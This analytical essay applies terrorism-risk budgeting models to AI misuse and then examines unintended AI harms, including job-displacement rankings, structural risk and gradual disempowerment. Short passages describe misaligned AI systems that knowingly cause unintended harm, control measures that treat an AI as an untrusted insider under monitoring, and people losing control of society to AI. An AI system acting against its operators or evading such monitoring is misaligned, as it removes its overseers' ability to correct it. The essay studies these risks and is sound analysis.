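| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as well for both groups. Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers mostly used it. If the new defences pushed everyone to type B and these rates held, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. The 91% is based on only 11 attacks. The example also does not explain why elite attackers preferred the less successful method, although cost might be a reason. Still, an AI company that pooled its records of skilled and unskilled misusers could draw the same wrong conclusion about which kind of misuse its safeguards handle worst.

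### Can analysts put a probability on an adversary?

Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who had defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Ezell's group called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and argued that probabilities for attacks do not differ in kind from probabilities for storms or broken machines, because all of them depend on what the analyst knows at the time. In a later letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would work on real problems.

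Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also questioned how well experts predict conflict. Ezell had pointed to a US military forecasting project that aimed for 80% accuracy. According to an evaluation they quote, a naive model relying mainly on the recent past could come close to that target and still miss the start and end of every conflict.

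They also objected that a forecast can change what it predicts. If attackers learn how the defender has ranked five possible attacks, they might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The third attack then becomes the most likely, whichever one the analysts put there. An attacker unsure of what will work might instead copy the top entry, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate. Forecasts don't affect chance events such as storms in this way.

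Ezell and colleagues have the stronger argument on one point. In the two-plan case, a defender who knows that the attacker can research plan B can work out the right probabilities, 60% and 40%, and choose the split by ordinary expected value. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's decisions this way, but complain that users of the formula leave the modelling out. The dispute is therefore about how the formula is used in practice. Asking an expert for a single threat number hides the question of what the attacker might learn before acting. The counterexamples show that this can lead to bad decisions, but not how often it does. The alternative also requires judgement about which kinds of attacker knowledge are worth guarding against.

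### The same ten units, spent against chance and against an adversary

The best way to divide a budget depends on whether the threat is chance or an adaptive attacker, even when everyone agrees on the damage. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves both problems for the case in which each unit of spending removes a fixed amount of damage. A defender facing chance events should concentrate spending on the sites where it prevents the most expected harm, while one facing an adversary should spread it to reduce the damage at whichever site would be worst hit.

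Take an invented budget of 10 units and three harms, exactly one of which will occur.

| | Damage | Damage removed per unit | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 100 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Harm B | 80 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Harm C | 30 | 10 | 0.7 |

If the outcome is left to chance, a unit spent on C prevents 0.7 × 10 = 7 of expected damage, a unit on B prevents 1, and a unit on A prevents 0.5. The defender spends 3 units on C, which removes its damage, and the other 7 on B. The expected damage is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.7 × 0 = 19. But an adversary who saw this budget would choose A, where the defender spent nothing, and do 100 damage.

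If an adversary chooses among A, B and C, the probabilities no longer matter, and the defender reduces the largest possible damage. The first 4 units bring A down from 100 to 80, level with B. The remaining 6 go equally to A and B and bring both to 65, which is now the most damage the adversary can do. C gets nothing because its damage of 30 is well below that maximum, and it would get a share only if the budget exceeded 24 units. If the event turns out to be random instead, the expected damage is 6.5 + 13 + 21 = 40.5, more than twice what a different allocation could have achieved.

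Many organisations would instead spend in proportion to expected loss. The expected losses without any protection are 10, 16 and 21, so they would spend about 2.1, 3.4 and 4.5 units.

| Budget | A | B | C | Expected damage under chance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| Best against chance | 0 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 100 |
| Best against an adversary | 7 | 3 | 0 | 40.5 | 65 |
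| In proportion to expected loss | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 21.5 | 89.4 |
| Compromise | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 21.75 | 72.5 |

Proportional spending is not the best choice in either case. It wastes about 1.5 units on C, which needs only 3. Moving those units to A and B in proportion helps a little, but the results, 20.3 and 86.5, are still worse than the best in each column. Proportional spending is common practice, but Golany and colleagues likewise found that neither of their solutions matches it.

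The compromise in the last row is for a defender who doesn't know which problem it faces. Moving a unit from B to A, starting from the best budget against chance, lowers the worst case by 5 and raises the expected damage under chance by only 0.5. If *q* is the probability that an adversary is choosing, the move is worth making when 5*q* > 0.5(1 − *q*), or *q* is above about 9%. The defender keeps moving units until A and B are level at 72.5. Lowering the worst case further means taking money from C, which raises expected damage under chance by 6.25 for every 2.5 off the worst case. This is worth doing only if *q* is above about 71%.

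The same budget is best for any probability of an adversary between 9% and 71%, so the defender doesn't need a precise estimate. The range depends on the numbers chosen. It is wide here because C is very cheap to remove and quite likely to occur, which means even a defender worried about an adversary should deal with it first. A funder facing both criminals and accidents may often be in this position, where some cheap work on frequent harms is worth paying for under almost any view of the adversary.

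### Attackers who try harder, and attackers who go elsewhere

The three-harm example lets the adversary choose a target but not how hard to try. In Zhuang and Bier (2007), *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, the attacker also chooses an amount of effort after seeing the defences. In one of their illustrations, with *a* for the attacker's effort and *d* for the defender's spending, the chance of damage is *a* ÷ 10(*a* + *d* + 1). If success is worth *u* to the attacker and each unit of effort costs 1, the best effort is:

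*a* = √(*u*(*d* + 1) ÷ 10) − (*d* + 1)

If this is negative, the attacker does not attack. The attacker never attacks a target worth 10 or less. If a target is worth between 10 and 40, any increase in defence reduces the attacker's effort. If it is worth more than 40, a little defence makes the attacker try harder to make up for the lower chance of success, and only heavier defence makes the attack less worthwhile. Applying the formula to two targets gives these results.

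| | Target worth 25 | Target worth 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in defence | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 11.5 |
| Attacker's effort | Falls from 0.58 to 0.44 | Rises from 6.1 to 12.5 |
| Chance of damage before | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Chance after, if effort had stayed the same | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Actual chance after | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Defence needed to deter the attack altogether | 1.5 | 49 |

Defence lowers the chance of damage in both cases. A defender who ignored how the attacker would respond would underrate defence at the less valuable target and overrate it at the more valuable one. The defender might therefore take too much money away from protection against accidents.

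In the model, if AI halved the cost of the attacker's effort, the effect on effort would be the same as doubling the value of the target. A target worth 25 would then count as 50, above the threshold of 40, so a small amount of defence would provoke more effort instead of less. Complete deterrence would take 4 units instead of 1.5. The exact figures depend on a formula chosen for convenience, and Zhuang and Bier intended their model for qualitative insight, not for setting budgets.

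Attackers can also switch targets, so a defender who is unsure what the attacker values can make a minor site too secure (Bier 2005, *Choosing What to Protect*). Suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of 10 at a minor site and 100 at a major one, and attacks on the major site succeed half the time. Suppose also that the attacker's chance of picking each site is proportional to the chance of success there. If attacks on the minor site succeed only 10% of the time, the attacker picks the major site five times in six, and the expected loss is about 42. If attacks on the minor site also succeed half the time, the attacker picks each site equally often, and the expected loss falls to 27.5. These numbers are invented, but Bier finds the effect is general in her model. She suggests that occasional small attacks may even be a sign that a defence is working.

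Her conclusion weakens if attacking takes resources, because better protection at the minor site may then deter some attackers altogether. It also depends on one defender protecting both sites. If each site has its own defender, each gains by pushing the attacker towards the other, and together they spend too much. Bier gives the example of the US Postal Service, whose security measures may have moved some of the risk to private carriers such as Federal Express.

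AI companies are separate defenders too. If a banned user moves to another company's model or an open-weight one, the first company's safeguards protect its reputation more than they protect the public. But Bier notes that one defender's protection can also benefit others, as when one organisation's computer security stops a virus from reaching them. Each defender is then tempted to spend too little. An AI company that shares what it learns about a criminal group helps its competitors catch the same group. A regulator deciding whether to require more safeguards would want to know how many banned users give up and how many move elsewhere. A company cannot see this from its own records of banned accounts.

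Defenders also have to decide what to reveal about their defences. In both Bier's model and Zhuang and Bier's, the defender usually does better by announcing them, because the attacker then avoids the well-protected targets or gives up. This result depends on the defender being able to divide protection among targets in any proportion. A government that can afford air marshals on only a few flights should keep those flights secret. For much the same reason, a company with only enough investigators to review one suspicious account in fifty should probably keep secret which accounts it reviews.

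Announcements can also expose a defender's weaknesses. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines a related problem, in which only the defender knows which sites are weak. A hospital that suddenly spends heavily on its pharmacy system may reveal to a watchful gang that the system is vulnerable.

### Protecting many targets at once

Protecting sites one at a time stops being worth the cost as the number of sites grows. Bier shows that if many targets look alike to the defender, the chance of an attack on any one of them shrinks towards zero while the cost of protecting it stays the same. Suppose that hardening one hospital costs $100,000 a year and would prevent a $5 million loss if a gang attacked it, and that the gang attacks one hospital a year at random. Hardening each hospital is worth $250,000 a year if there are 20 of them,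 but only $5,000 if there are 1,000, which is far less than it costs.

Zhuang and Bier find that adding targets can also shift a defender's spending from attacks to natural disasters. In a numerical example, a defender with a single target puts essentially all its effort into protecting it against attack. When a second target is added that the attacker values far more, the defender protects that target against attack and the first against natural disaster. They conclude that the US Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasised terrorism.

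Measures that cover every target avoid the problem of having many targets to defend. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who can spend on individual sites or on border defence, intelligence and operations against terrorist groups, which protect all the sites if they succeed. The paper also covers threats that are partly strategic and partly natural, such as disease, which could come from a bioterrorist or an ordinary outbreak.

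The three-harm example shows how effective a general measure has to be to compete with targeted spending. Suppose each unit spent on a general measure removes 3 from every harm, while a targeted unit removes 5 or 10 from a single harm. Against an adversary, the defender should still spend the first 4 units on A to bring it level with B. After that, each targeted unit has to be split between A and B and lowers the worst case by only 2.5, so the general measure is better. Spending the remaining 6 units on it instead of on A and B gives a worst case of 62 rather than 65, and expected damage under chance of 27 rather than 40.5.

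Against chance events, the defender should put all 10 units into the general measure. That leaves damages of 70, 50 and 0, so the expected damage is 17 instead of 19 and the worst case is 70 instead of 100. With ten equally bad targets instead of two, a targeted unit would lower the worst case by only 0.5, and even a weak general measure could lower it by more.

This gives some support to those who favour resilience in AI policy. Brown and Cox also recommend that governments work out which investments would do most to keep infrastructure running, instead of guessing where the risk is highest. For instance, an attack on an electricity substation matters mainly if it causes a blackout, and spare capacity would also prevent a blackout after an accident. But if the general measure in the example did nothing for A, an adversary would choose A.

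### When to buy intelligence

A defender can also spend money on finding out what the attacker will do. In the two-plan case, if the attacker can research plan B, a defender who learns which plan the attacker has chosen can guard heavily against it every time. This cuts expected deaths from 144,000 with the split to 72,000. If the attacker cannot research anything, the same intelligence is worthless, because the defender already knows that the attacker will choose plan B and would make the same decision without it.

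Intelligence is rarely certain, so suppose that reports name the right plan 80% of the time. When a report names plan B, the defender should guard heavily against B. When it names plan A, the defender should still split the defence, because plan B is so much more dangerous that even a 20% chance of error is too high. This rule gives 115,200 expected deaths, 28,800 fewer than always splitting. A report that names B is worth acting on if the source is right more than about 62% of the time. For a report that names A, the threshold is about 98%. Intelligence that contradicts the defender's expectations is therefore potentially more valuable, but it has to be much more reliable.

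Intelligence is most valuable when there are many targets and the attacker has a reason to prefer a few of them. If the hospital regulator learned that the gang would attack only 20 particular hospitals out of 1,000, hardening those 20 would cost $2 million and prevent a loss of $5 million, so the information would be worth up to $3 million. If the gang chose the 20 only because they were easy targets, it would move on to the other 980 once those 20 were hardened, and the spending would prevent very little loss. Bier makes this distinction for tall buildings. Protecting a few famous ones is worthwhile if terrorists care about those specific buildings, but a technology that protected only buildings of more than 100 storeys would have little public benefit if terrorists were willing to attack a 99-storey building instead.

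Some intelligence also makes attacking more difficult or risky, since a group whose plans are known may fail or end up in prison. Bier thinks that making attacks more difficult or risky may be more effective than hardening targets when there are too many targets to protect. Doing so can raise or lower the value of spending on protection. If attacking is easy and safe, a moderate increase in difficulty or risk makes protection more valuable, because a little more protection may now deter attackers. If attacking is already difficult or risky, a further increase makes attacks so unlikely that protection is hardly worth buying.

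For AI misuse, the most valuable intelligence may be as basic as the number of capable groups. In the invented comparison between a cyberattack and a fraud, the ranking depended on whether there were 10 such groups or 100, so a better count could change how the budget is divided. More detail about how one gang writes its prompts probably would not, unless it revealed a cheaper way to stop the gang.

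### Where AI harms strain the assumptions

In these models, the defender knows how much damage each attack would do, but estimates for AI harms can differ by a factor of ten or more, and worst-case planning is very sensitive to such differences. If the damage from harm A might be 200 instead of 100, the best budget against an adversary puts all 10 units into A, and B would get nothing until A had received 24. The best budget against chance does not change, because a unit spent on A still prevents only 0.5 of expected damage. The budget of a funder who plans purely for the worst case therefore depends heavily on whoever gives the highest damage estimate. Weighing the worst case against the expected damage, as in the compromise budget, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

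The models also start from a list of targets. Hospitals and power stations are easy to list, but people keep finding new uses for general-purpose AI models, and the next kind of fraud may have victims nobody thought to include. Powell and Bier both allow for a defender who is unsure which targets the attacker prefers, but that is a smaller problem than not knowing what the targets are. General measures are more useful when the list is incomplete, because some also protect targets missing from it.

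The assumption that a single attacker strikes once is probably the weakest for AI. Terrorists have often hit several targets on the same day, and Zhuang and Bier show that attackers who like large gambles may find two targets worth attacking together when neither would be worth attacking alone. AI could let attackers strike several targets at once with far fewer resources. If an adversary could strike all three harms in the earlier example, the total damage would matter instead of the largest single item. The budget designed against a single strike, 7, 3 and 0, leaves total damage of 160. The budget designed against chance, 0, 7 and 3, leaves 145, the lowest total that targeted spending can achieve. Against an adversary powerful enough to attack everything, the defender should therefore go back to removing as much damage as possible per unit spent.

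Attackers also vary in how carefully they choose targets. A state's hackers may study defences for months, while an amateur with a chatbot may send the same deceptive email to everyone, which for any one hospital is close to a chance event. Bier's model leaves out the hackers who prefer well-defended systems for the challenge. The probability *q* in the compromise budget therefore depends partly on which of these attackers use AI most, and this may differ between fraud and biological weapons.

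Actual budgets are often so far from the optimum that these refinements would not matter. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) observes that spending on homeland security and emergency preparedness does not follow a strict framework for reducing risk. According to Bier, Congress guaranteed every US state 0.75% of the money for certain terrorism grants, so Wyoming received more per person than New York. A rough division between strategic and chance risks would have improved on that without precise estimates of either. Structural harms do not fit neatly on either side of this division, because nobody chooses a target but the probabilities still change with what companies and regulators do.

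## Harms that nobody intends

Many AI harms involve no attacker. A triage tool can misjudge a patient, a company can replace its clerks with software, and an AI developer can cut short its safety testing to keep up with competitors. These harms do not fit naturally into threat-based prioritisation. Vulnerability-based prioritisation handles many of them better, but it has difficulty when a harm reaches everyone and weakens the institutions that would normally help people cope.

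### Accidents, side effects and structural harms

An accident happens when an AI system fails at its task, for example by recommending the wrong treatment. A side effect comes from ordinary use of a system that works. A clerk may lose a job to software that does it well, and a nurse who relies on a triage tool may slowly lose the skill to work without it. A structural harm comes from the incentives that many actors face, as when several AI developers each cut safety work because they expect the others to, even if all would prefer to be careful.

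A funder can often reduce accidents by helping one organisation at a time, but this may achieve nothing against a structural harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies are developing a medical model and hospitals will adopt whichever is released first. An untested model has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and a tested one has a 2% chance. If a funder pays one company to test its model, the testing delays its release, a competitor releases first, and the risk stays at 10%. Paying four companies has the same result, because the fifth releases first. A rule requiring all five to test their models would cut the risk to 2%.

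Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts were missing harms of this kind because they sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. The paper added a third category, structure, and compared studying it to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche instead of what set the avalanche off. In one of its examples, AI helps a country track another country's missiles and submarines. The other country, no longer sure it could retaliate after a first strike, may escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even though no AI system malfunctioned or was misused.

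They also treat job losses as structural. Someone allocating a budget still has reason to separate side effects from structural harms, because side effects often fall on an identifiable group, such as clerks. The distinction is not sharp, since an employer may automate only because its competitors have.

Calling a harm an accident can also obscure negligence. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to mean that negligent but unintended disasters fall between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A regulator who accepts that suggestion too quickly may stop looking for someone to hold liable.

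Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. It divides the risks into four categories. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one of them would not have prevented the harm.

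"Knowingly" here covers any cause that lies in the system or its training, even one the system could not put into words. A loan system that has learned to reject applicants from minority groups is therefore misaligned. By contrast, a medical system that decides badly because doctors passed on key information by word of mouth instead of recording it digitally has made a mistake. The table compares the categories.

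| Harm | Kind of harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool lacks information that doctors shared orally | Accident | Accident | Mistake |
| A tool has learned a bias against some patients | Accident | Accident | Misalignment |
| Software replaces clerks | Side effect | Structure | Structural risk |
| Developers cut safety work to compete | Structural harm | Structure | Structural risk |

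Many of the harms people worry about are unintended. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built the catalogue of 1,725 risks from which the Delphi study took its list of 24. Of the 1,480 risks they could classify by cause, they coded 35% as unintentional and 35% as intentional. For the rest, the intent was unclear in the sources.

The intentional share overstates how many of these risks involve an adversary. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which could include clerical job losses that a company expects when it automates its office. The percentages are also shares of entries in a catalogue. They do not measure how often the harms occur or how bad they are, so they do not justify giving unintended harms 35% of a funder's budget.

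### Three ways to fit these harms into a threat-based ranking

An analyst who ranks risks by adversary can leave unintended harms out, widen the word "threat" to include them, or name a stand-in adversary.

Shah and colleagues leave out most harms that nobody intends, setting aside mistakes and structural risks to concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They are concerned with harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and they think a mistake is unlikely to cause that by itself. Testing and other safety engineering have made such severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect these practices to work as well on AI. They add that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop a mistake. They set aside structural risks because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer cannot easily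 create.

These reasons are sensible for a technical team at an AI company but weaker for a funder or regulator, who can help build institutions and also has to care about harms well short of catastrophe. Defences against adversaries may not help much with those harms. For example, a filter that blocks malicious requests will not catch a wrong answer to an honest question about chest pain.

The two omissions also affect each other. Shah and colleagues think a mistake is most likely to cause severe harm in scientific research, if an AI system develops a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger, and in military use, where competition may lead countries to deploy AI despite the risks. In the military case, competition is a structural pressure that removes the safety engineering that justified setting mistakes aside.

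Defining "threat" more broadly keeps unintended harms on the list. NIST does this by including human error, equipment failure and natural disasters among its threat sources. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls such accidents an "emerging threat" in its subtitle. But most of the threat-based method doesn't apply to these harms, because a faulty update has no motives to profile and no attack stages to interrupt. The list also grows much longer, and a short list was one of the main attractions of starting from adversaries. NIST's wider list still omits competition between companies, so it covers the administrator who installs a bad update but not the commercial pressure that led the supplier to skip testing it.

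An analyst who uses a stand-in adversary treats the source of harm as if it had hostile aims. Shah and colleagues apply this to misalignment by treating an AI system as an "untrusted insider", like a bank employee who might steal. They limit the system's access and monitor its actions, so that safety does not depend on having trained it well. This is reasonable for an AI system that might work against its operators.

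Imagining an adversary suits a triage tool less well. A team that plays the adversary will look for the input that does the most damage, which may be a combination of symptoms that no patient ever has, while the tool misjudges second-language speakers every day. As the earlier three-harm example showed, a budget designed against an adversary can leave far more expected damage than necessary when harms come at random. An imagined adversary also misleads when the harm is structural. If a regulator blames the race between the five medical companies on the most reckless one and shuts that company down, the other four still have the same reason to skip testing.

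### Ranking workers by exposure and capacity to adapt

Job loss from AI needs no adversary, but workers' exposure to it can still be ranked. The Delphi panel considered it one of the larger unintended harms, giving inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures in place. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, ranked 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of US workers.

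Manning and Aguirre took their measure of exposure from earlier research that estimated how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could help with. High exposure does not mean that a job will disappear, because AI may make the worker more productive instead. They then used four measures of adaptive capacity to assess how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs.

| Measure | How they calculated it | Why it matters after a job loss |
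|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth, without homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | Workers with savings can afford to search for longer |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to the skills used in other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones | Workers whose skills transfer lose less in earnings |
| Local job density | Workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation live | Dense areas offer more jobs |
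| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or older, which counts against the occupation | In one US study, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44 |

To combine the measures, Manning and Aguirre expressed each as standard deviations above or below the average occupation, reversed the sign for age, and converted the mean of the four into a percentile. Suppose an occupation is 1.0 standard deviations below average on savings, 0.5 below on skills, 0.3 above on job density and 0.8 above on age. Its mean is (−1.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8) ÷ 4, or −0.5. They weighted the four measures equally because they had no firm basis for other weights.

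Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.502. The most exposed quarter of the workforce contains 37.1 million people, and 26.5 million of them work in occupations with above-median capacity. Only 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all the workers covered, work in occupations that are also in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, the number would be about 9.3 million. Savings explain much of the pattern, since highly exposed occupations tend to pay well.

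The table lists eight of the highly exposed occupations in order of exposure. A capacity of 14 means that the average worker in the occupation is better placed to adapt than 14% of US workers. Manning and Aguirre use the score in the last column, √(exposure × (1 − capacity)), to shade a chart.

| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Capacity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 53,000 | 82% | 29 | 0.76 |
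| Legal secretaries | 155,000 | 75% | 37 | 0.69 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 111,000 | 68% | 100 | about 0 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 | 0.69 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 60% | 100 | about 0 |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 | 0.71 |
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 58% | 11 | 0.72 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 | 0.62 |

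By exposure alone, web designers rank third and general office clerks last. When capacity is also counted, the designers and marketing managers drop off the list, while the clerks and secretaries remain. The group of 6.1 million workers covers ten occupations, and three of them (general office clerks, medical secretaries, and other secretaries and administrative assistants) account for about 5 million. Exposure alone would still have caught some of these workers, since administrative support has the highest average exposure of any major occupational group. Measuring capacity mainly helps by removing well-off professionals from the list.

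The list also depends on how the analyst combines the two measures. Interpreters have the highest combined score of the eight, but they are not among the 6.1 million because their capacity is just above the bottom quarter. Moving the cut-off from the 25th percentile to about the 30th would add interpreters, receptionists, insurance claims clerks and tax preparers and raise the total to about 7.4 million.

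*Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a companion article for the Brookings Institution, estimates that 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women. The group's share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois. But the differences between places are small, with the share ranging from 2.4% to 6.9% across metropolitan areas and averaging 3.9%. A retraining programme that chose its participants by town would therefore mostly reach other people, and choosing by occupation would work better. Manning and colleagues suggest using the measure to decide which workers to collect more data on, and possibly who should qualify for help in changing jobs.

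Neither measure predicts who will lose their job, and the study does not estimate what any programme would achieve per dollar. An occupation's average also hides large differences between its workers. A network architect who is 30, lives in San Francisco and has varied experience could probably find new work more easily than one who is 56 and has spent a whole career at a small company in a small market.

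A deeper problem is that AI may both threaten people's jobs and reduce their capacity to cope with losing them. In an invented example, a secretary could move into either clerical work, with 2 million jobs and a skill similarity of 0.9, or care work, with 3 million jobs and a similarity of 0.4. If neither occupation is growing, the secretary's transferability is (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4) ÷ 5, or 0.6. If AI eliminates the clerical jobs as well as the secretary's own, it falls to 0.4. Manning and colleagues accept that their index is most informative when job losses are isolated, because the evidence behind it comes mainly from local events such as plant closures.

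### Checking a ranking against records

Incident records can correct a ranking when the harm is frequent. If a hospital uses a triage tool on 73,000 patients a year and the tool makes a dangerous error with one in a thousand, the hospital will have about six cases to study each month. It can find out which patients the tool misjudges and whether a fix has worked. If the error occurs once in a million patients, the hospital will wait nearly 14 years on average for a single case.

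Records also contain only the errors that people notice. Suppose the tool misjudges 40 first-language speakers and 30 second-language speakers in a year, and staff catch half of the errors in the first group but only a tenth of those in the second. The records will show 20 errors for first-language speakers and 3 for second-language speakers, so the language problem will look minor.

A record of harm can consist of aggregate statistics rather than separate incidents. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll data on millions of US workers up to June 2026 to track employment as AI spread. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. However, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young workers in less exposed occupations. This gap has widened steadily since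 they first reported it, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

This result is a problem for anyone who uses the adaptive capacity index as a forecast, because an older workforce counts as a weakness in the index. The two studies are compatible, since Manning and Aguirre estimate how much losing a job would harm workers, while the payroll data show how many people have jobs. Employment among young people can fall without any dismissals if companies hire fewer of them, and an index of how people recover from dismissal does not cover those who were never hired. Manning and Aguirre also acknowledge that the evidence on younger workers is mixed and that early losses can compound over a career. A policymaker who relied on the index alone might help clerks in their fifties and overlook new graduates.

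Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll data to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, so anything else that hit the exposed occupations harder could look like an effect of AI. Payrolls also don't show what happens to people who do not find work. Like any record, they show a harm only after it has begun, which is a serious drawback if the harm is hard to reverse.

### When everyone is exposed

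Some unintended harms might not single out any group. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control over society without any AI system plotting to take it. They start from the premise that large institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because institutions have always needed people to do the work.

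In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses need people as both workers and customers. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Culture depends on people too, because an idea that destroyed its followers would usually die out with them. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after them. Companies that keep close human oversight of AI may lose business to faster competitors that do not, and governments may feel similar pressure from rival states.

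Kulveit and colleagues offer oil-rich states as a partial precedent. A government funded by oil depends less on taxes and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. This supports the claim that a government's dependence on its citizens matters, but oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and there is no known example of a state that needs neither.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that although a healthy institution might correct a failing one, influence between institutions can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. A remedy may also move the problem somewhere else. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports people from taxes on AI profits, citizens will depend on the government for their income, but the government will no longer depend on their taxes. This would reduce the economic problem but leave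 people with less power to insist that the payments continue.

An exposure ranking of occupations fails here because it leaves out the systems that workers in all of them depend on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a displaced worker needs 18 months to find a new job. A clerk has savings for 4 months and an analyst for 12, and state benefits cover another 6 months for each. The clerk is 8 months short and the analyst has enough, so help should go to clerks. If the state stops paying benefits, the clerk is 14 months short and the analyst 6. The clerk still ranks first, but the benefits system now matters more than any single occupation.

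An analyst could improve the list by adding the benefits system, the courts and the electoral system, and ranking them by how badly their failure would hurt people. But the argument is that these institutions weaken together and that protecting one can further strain another. Ranking them by exposure would not help either, because almost everyone depends on all three.

The argument is a forecast, and parts of it are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption might not hold if job losses cut household spending, because companies might then have less money and less reason to invest in AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to control a growing share of spending, but this has not happened yet, and the payroll data show no economy-wide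 job losses. Those data are not enough to judge the forecast, because an early stage of gradual disempowerment could look like prosperity, with fast growth and rising incomes.

### Tracing causes without an attacker

Hazard analysis can help with harms that are too rare or too new to appear in records. The analyst starts with a loss to prevent, whether or not anyone intends it, works out who or what controls each step that could lead to it, and asks how each control might be missing, wrong, late or switched off. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI system that runs a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a power cut. A hazard analyst would ask how that information is supposed to reach the system, and what would block an unsafe instruction if it did not.

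Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this kind of tracing with a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found causes further back. The table lists these causes, with examples of what might have helped at each step.

| Where to look | What investigators found | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The vision system | It detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash | Nothing, since detection was early enough |
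| The emergency brake | Engineers had deliberately turned it off | An independent check before road tests |
| The engineers | They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars | Test goals that put safety ahead of a smooth ride |
| The company | Staff felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit | Regulation and legal liability that apply to every company |

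If the incident record had stopped at the first explanation, money would have gone towards better vision systems. Tracing the causes also shows how an accident can have a structural cause, which people tend to miss when they sort harms into separate categories.

But in this case investigators already knew what had gone wrong. An analyst working before the crash would have faced many possible failures and could not have told from the tracing alone which was most likely. Hazard analysis identifies places to intervene but doesn't rank them, so a funder still has to estimate likelihoods and costs. The analyst also has to decide where to stop tracing, since the chain could continue from the chief executive to investors and the wider market. Each step back covers more future accidents but is harder for any one regulator to change.

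Hazard analysis works best when engineers can state in advance what counts as safe. Shah and colleagues cite an AI system for cooling data centres whose developers used a shield, a separate check that each action was safe before the system carried it out. The check was possible because the data centre had a known safe operating range.

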